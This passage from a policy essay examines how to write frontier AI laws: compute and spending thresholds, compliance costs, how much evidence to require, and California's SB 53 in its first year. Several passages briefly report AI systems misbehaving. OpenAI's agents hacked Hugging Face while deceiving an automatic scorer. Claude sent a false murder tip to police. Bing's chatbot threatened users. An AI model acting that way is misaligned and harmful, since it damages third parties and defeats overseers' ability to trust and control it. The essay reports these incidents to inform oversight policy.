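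Evaluators with access to private records should also repeat Wang and colleagues' study. If they found that most companies protected their weights well but had not disclosed it, the low scores would be much less worrying. If they found the same gaps, three years of promises would have failed to close them, even though companies already had a commercial reason to protect their weights.

Since January 2026, California has legally required large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, while their promises under the White House accord remain unenforceable. Researchers could check whether the same companies keep both kinds of commitment equally well. If they do, a law adds little beyond making the promises public. If they mostly keep the commitments they can be fined for breaking, legislators should make the rest legally binding.

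## Whether workable rules can be written before the evidence is complete

Even when a danger warrants regulation, a law may cover the wrong companies, come before anyone knows what to require, or come after the harm has happened. Legislators who want to regulate frontier AI have to decide which companies to cover while the technology keeps changing, and how much evidence to wait for when the companies hold most of it.

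### How compute thresholds work

The EU and California both decide which models to regulate mainly by counting the calculations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion additions or multiplications). California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26.

A developer can estimate the total before training starts. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer does about six operations per weight, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight afterwards. The total is therefore roughly:

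*operations = 6 × number of weights × number of tokens*

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the European threshold but less than two fifths of the Californian one. If Meta released the same model today, it would have to assess the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents in Europe, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so slightly more than 6.2 × 10^25 further operations of this kind would bring the model under the law.

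Compute thresholds are popular for good reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that developers know in advance whether they will be covered and that there are established ways to measure compute. An inspector who distrusts a developer's figure can check it against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. But the California experts advise against using compute alone, because it measures danger only indirectly.

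Training computation becomes a worse stand-in for capability as training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25 in two years, and eight months later it would take less than the European threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek's R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public model at mathematics and programming in January 2025, is based on a model that took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, a third of the European threshold.

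Thresholds based on training compute can also miss models that gain ability from heavier computing at the time of use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, which does better on many tasks when it has longer to reason before answering. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly fell short of the threshold in SB 1047. A company could also run hundreds of small models as a team, each below the threshold, however capable they were together.

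Officials must also decide what counts as training. The EU's Act includes the computation used to generate artificial training data, whereas SB 53's definition does not mention it. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 7 × 10^25 to generate practice problems for it. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU's Act, but perhaps only 4 × 10^25 under SB 53. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise harder cases, such as training runs that fail and restart, models that keep learning after release, and a cheap new model built on a design that a covered model discovered. Regulators can settle each of these, but developers near the threshold will have a reason to choose whichever method exempts them.

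A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, ordinary models pass it while the most advanced ones move further beyond it. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this hardly matters if the law only makes developers register their models, since the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. It matters much more if the law requires an audit or a licence.

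### Other ways to draw the line

| Threshold based on | When a developer knows it is covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | Misses efficient models and those that reason for longer |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | After training | Gives developers a reason not to test |
| Estimated risk | After training, and only roughly | Depends on guesses, often the developer's own |
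| Number of users | After release | Misses harm during development |
| Company revenue | Once a year | Misses rich start-ups with nothing to sell |
| Company spending on AI research | When it sets its budget | Misses cheap projects |

Tests of dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what legislators care about. But if a bad result brings a company under the law, a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to test. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by requiring tests for every model above a fairly low compute threshold and imposing the expensive duties only where the results are worrying. Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend using compute as a first filter of this kind. This filter would still miss a model as efficient as R1 unless the threshold was very low.

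Estimated risk would be an even better basis for rules, but no one can yet estimate it well. For now, as Koessler and colleagues warned, a limit on risk mostly gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

The EU's law gives regulators some discretion. Its compute threshold is only a presumption, and regulators can also designate a model because of its test results or its reach, for instance if it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert them to a model that falls below the numerical thresholds. This discretion makes the law harder to evade but also makes it harder for developers to predict how it will apply.

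### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company as a whole. In their sample wording, a law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year or plans to do so this year. They compare frontier developers with banks, which officials supervise as whole institutions because their products and risks change constantly. Drugs, by contrast, can be approved one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

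The comparison is a good one because some of the danger at an AI company does not come from any single model. The company might fail to guard a valuable algorithm, or it might hire a saboteur. It might also own a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge, which could be dangerous only in combination. Spending is also easier for legislators to follow than training methods.

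A threshold based on company size can miss a small company that builds an important model. The *California Report* warns against ordinary measures of size for this reason, citing DeepSeek as an example. It adds that such measures can also catch a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI spending would leave out the huge company but could still miss the small one.

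SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold, which leaves a different gap. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about risks from models they use internally. A start-up that had raised $5 billion but sold nothing could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and use it to design a successor. Until the company released something, its main duty would be to report critical incidents. A spending threshold would cover this company. Legislators could combine the strengths of both approaches by covering any developer that either spends above a set amount or has a model with dangerous abilities.

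### Who bears the cost

A California Assembly committee first set SB 53's revenue threshold at $100 million to spare smaller start-ups the cost of complying. Legislators later raised the threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. According to an Assembly analysis, they made both changes to address opposition.

Reliable figures for the cost of complying with frontier AI laws are scarce. Casper and colleagues say that documentation is generally a light burden, partly because the leading developers had already promised to do much of the work, but they give no figure. The *California Report* likewise predicts that disclosure will cost little where companies already produce the information for their own use.

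Fixed compliance costs are a larger burden for smaller companies. Suppose compliance takes 20 employees at $400,000 each and $4 million in outside testing, for a total of $12 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $12 billion, 2.4% for one at California's $500 million threshold, and 60% for a start-up that takes in $20 million. Such costs can protect established companies from competition, and a company that expects to benefit may lobby for the rules that impose them.

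Exempting small developers removes most of this advantage. The history of SB 53 also offers little evidence that large companies wanted the law to keep rivals out, since the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The danger would be greater under a licensing system, where established companies could help write standards that only they could meet.

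Regulating uses of AI instead of models would not necessarily cost less, because a badly drafted law on uses can impose costs on thousands of companies, while a law on frontier models imposes them on a handful. Ball and Ramakrishnan examined a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI used in important decisions. The bill defined such decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

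### How much proof to wait for

Governor Newsom's changing position on SB 1047 illustrates the evidence dilemma. He vetoed the bill in 2024, writing that AI policy had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Two years later, after AI agents had hacked companies, he ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the bill, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. Newsom still defends the veto as right at the time, and the evidence was weaker in 2024. But a government that waits for incidents gets its evidence only after people have been harmed, and California was lucky that the first serious incidents did so little damage.

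Waiting for careful studies has a cost too, because the models change in the meantime, as they did after Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding a high standard of proof systematically favours doing nothing, because the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many of them have worked for the industry or taken its money. A clean record can also mislead, as it could have with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. Even if the chance of disaster was 1 in 20 on each flight, nine successes in a row were more likely than not.

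They also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco industry. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison is a useful warning, since some people do ask for evidence to delay a law. But it does not refute the calls for evidence, which also come from people who want the law to work.

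More importantly, they distinguish substantive rules from process rules. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do, for example by restricting the release of models with certain abilities. A process rule governs how the developer goes about it, for example by requiring a written risk assessment. They argue that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because process rules produce the missing information. They list fifteen process rules, including registration, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one.

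People who fear acting too early reply that bad rules last because companies build procedures around them, officials build careers on them, and legislators move on to other subjects. Process rules can also lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information those rules produced persuaded legislators, which is how democracy should work.

The recent history of AI law suggests that burdensome rules are less likely to become locked in than weak ones. Colorado replaced its law on AI discrimination before it took effect, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems when the standards were late. Companies that dislike a rule have the money and motive to fight it, whereas the people a weak rule fails to protect are usually less organised and may not know it has failed them.

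### The Californian compromise

The *California Report*, which Newsom commissioned after the veto, came out in June 2025. Its central idea, "trust but verify", is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted. Yet they had criticised an article led by Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, for its vague demands for evidence and its authors' undisclosed ties to industry.

The experts take a broad view of evidence. Nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm, they write, so legislators can also rely on simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries. To fill the gaps, they recommend:

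- making developers disclose how they obtain data, test their models and secure them;
- letting independent researchers look for flaws without the threat of a ban or a lawsuit, as computer-security researchers often can;
- protecting employees who report dangers, possibly even when the company has broken no law;
- requiring developers to report harmful incidents, while users may report them voluntarily.

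One proposal is to start with a narrow definition of a reportable incident and widen it as officials learn, since a flood of trivial reports would hide the important ones. This is sensible if officials do widen the definition. Until then, the state will learn mainly about dangers it has already thought of.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53 put much of this into law, and its first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

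The attack on Hugging Face did not count as a reportable loss of control because nobody was hurt. The agents' deception did not clearly count either, because the law covers only deception that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer. The law was intended to produce evidence, but it did not clearly require a report on the year's most informative accident.

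OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. In August it asked California to extend the law, which it had once opposed, to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the new duty to cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the attack on Hugging Face but would not cover the false murder tip that Claude sent to a police website, so a rule based on one incident may miss other kinds.

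In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a review of SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the law a critical first step and think it can show Congress how such a law works in practice. They also say that California needs more people able to evaluate models, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a way to address recursive self-improvement. The review is favorable, but it comes from people close to the law. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both the review and the *California Report*, so the admission that the state is not getting enough information carries more weight than the praise.

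Others with different views on regulation reach a similar conclusion. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, prefers SB 53 to SB 1047 but says that SB 53's value will depend on how the state carries it out. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which wants stricter rules, said that the law "may have made Californians somewhat safer, but certainly not safe".

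Little information is public so far. Incident reports and companies' summaries of internal risks are confidential, so officials may know much more than they have said. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary of incidents until January 2027.

California is already trying to fix the law. Governor Newsom says he has told agencies to speed up work on two recently signed acts, one on independent organisations that assess AI systems and the other on a state register of AI auditors. A new bill, AB 1, would make companies disclose loss-of-control incidents and would lower the casualty threshold from 50 to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The lower threshold makes sense for incident reports, which take little work to write. It would be more burdensome for safety frameworks, because there are many more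 ways a model could help injure one person than fifty.

### If-then rules, expiry dates and reviews

Under a disclosure requirement alone, a developer could accurately describe a severe danger and release the model the next day. An if-then rule addresses this by setting in advance what the developer must do if it finds a particular danger. For example, if a model substantially helps novices to grow a dangerous virus, its developer must restrict who can use it and keep the weights private. Holden Karnofsky made the case for such rules in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). People who disagree about whether a danger will ever arise can still agree on what to do if it does, and the restrictions impose little burden if the danger never arrives.

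A rule's wording determines whether developers must add safeguards while the evidence is uncertain. Suppose the rule concerns models that double a novice's chance of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in their trial, the plausible effects ranged from cutting that chance by about a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. Developers would have been free to release their models if the rule applied only once a study had *shown* a doubling, but would have had to add the safeguards if it applied until a study had *ruled out* a doubling. The second wording is better for pandemic risks, because a mistake would be so hard to reverse, but legislators should usually prefer the first for milder harms.

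An expiry date is a cruder safeguard against bad rules. The law lapses unless the legislature renews it, which forces a review but can also end a useful law by accident. A 2015 American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks had support from both parties, yet it lapsed for several weeks in 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over the budget. Expiry dates suit experimental restrictions better than basic duties such as incident reporting.

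Regular review is gentler, but it only works if someone can act on the results. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change these definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but in the final law only the legislature can. In the EU, the European Commission can adjust the compute threshold itself. Thresholds that go out of date this quickly are better left to an agency, within limits set by the legislature that prevent officials from gradually extending the law to every small company.

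### Signs that a rule has failed

When legislators pass a law, they should state what would count as failure, because afterwards its supporters and opponents will each find evidence for their own view. A threshold has failed if a model it doesn't cover causes a serious incident or does as well on tests of dangerous abilities as the models it covers. It is too wide if several rounds of assessment show that most of the covered models add no significant risk.

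A regulator could test auditors by giving them a model with a planted flaw and seeing how many find it. If most missed it, the audits would be providing false assurance. To assess the cost of compliance, the regulator could ask covered companies what they spend and watch whether developers just below the threshold avoid growing past it. If compliance took several percent of a smaller developer's revenue without uncovering any dangers, the regulator would need to reduce the duties.

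The best measure of an incident-reporting rule is the share of serious incidents that officials first learn about from the required reports, rather than from victims, journalists or a company's voluntary announcement. The summary due from January will provide a first test. Companies disclosed dozens of loss-of-control incidents in 2026, so if the state's count for that year is close to zero, the definition is too narrow.
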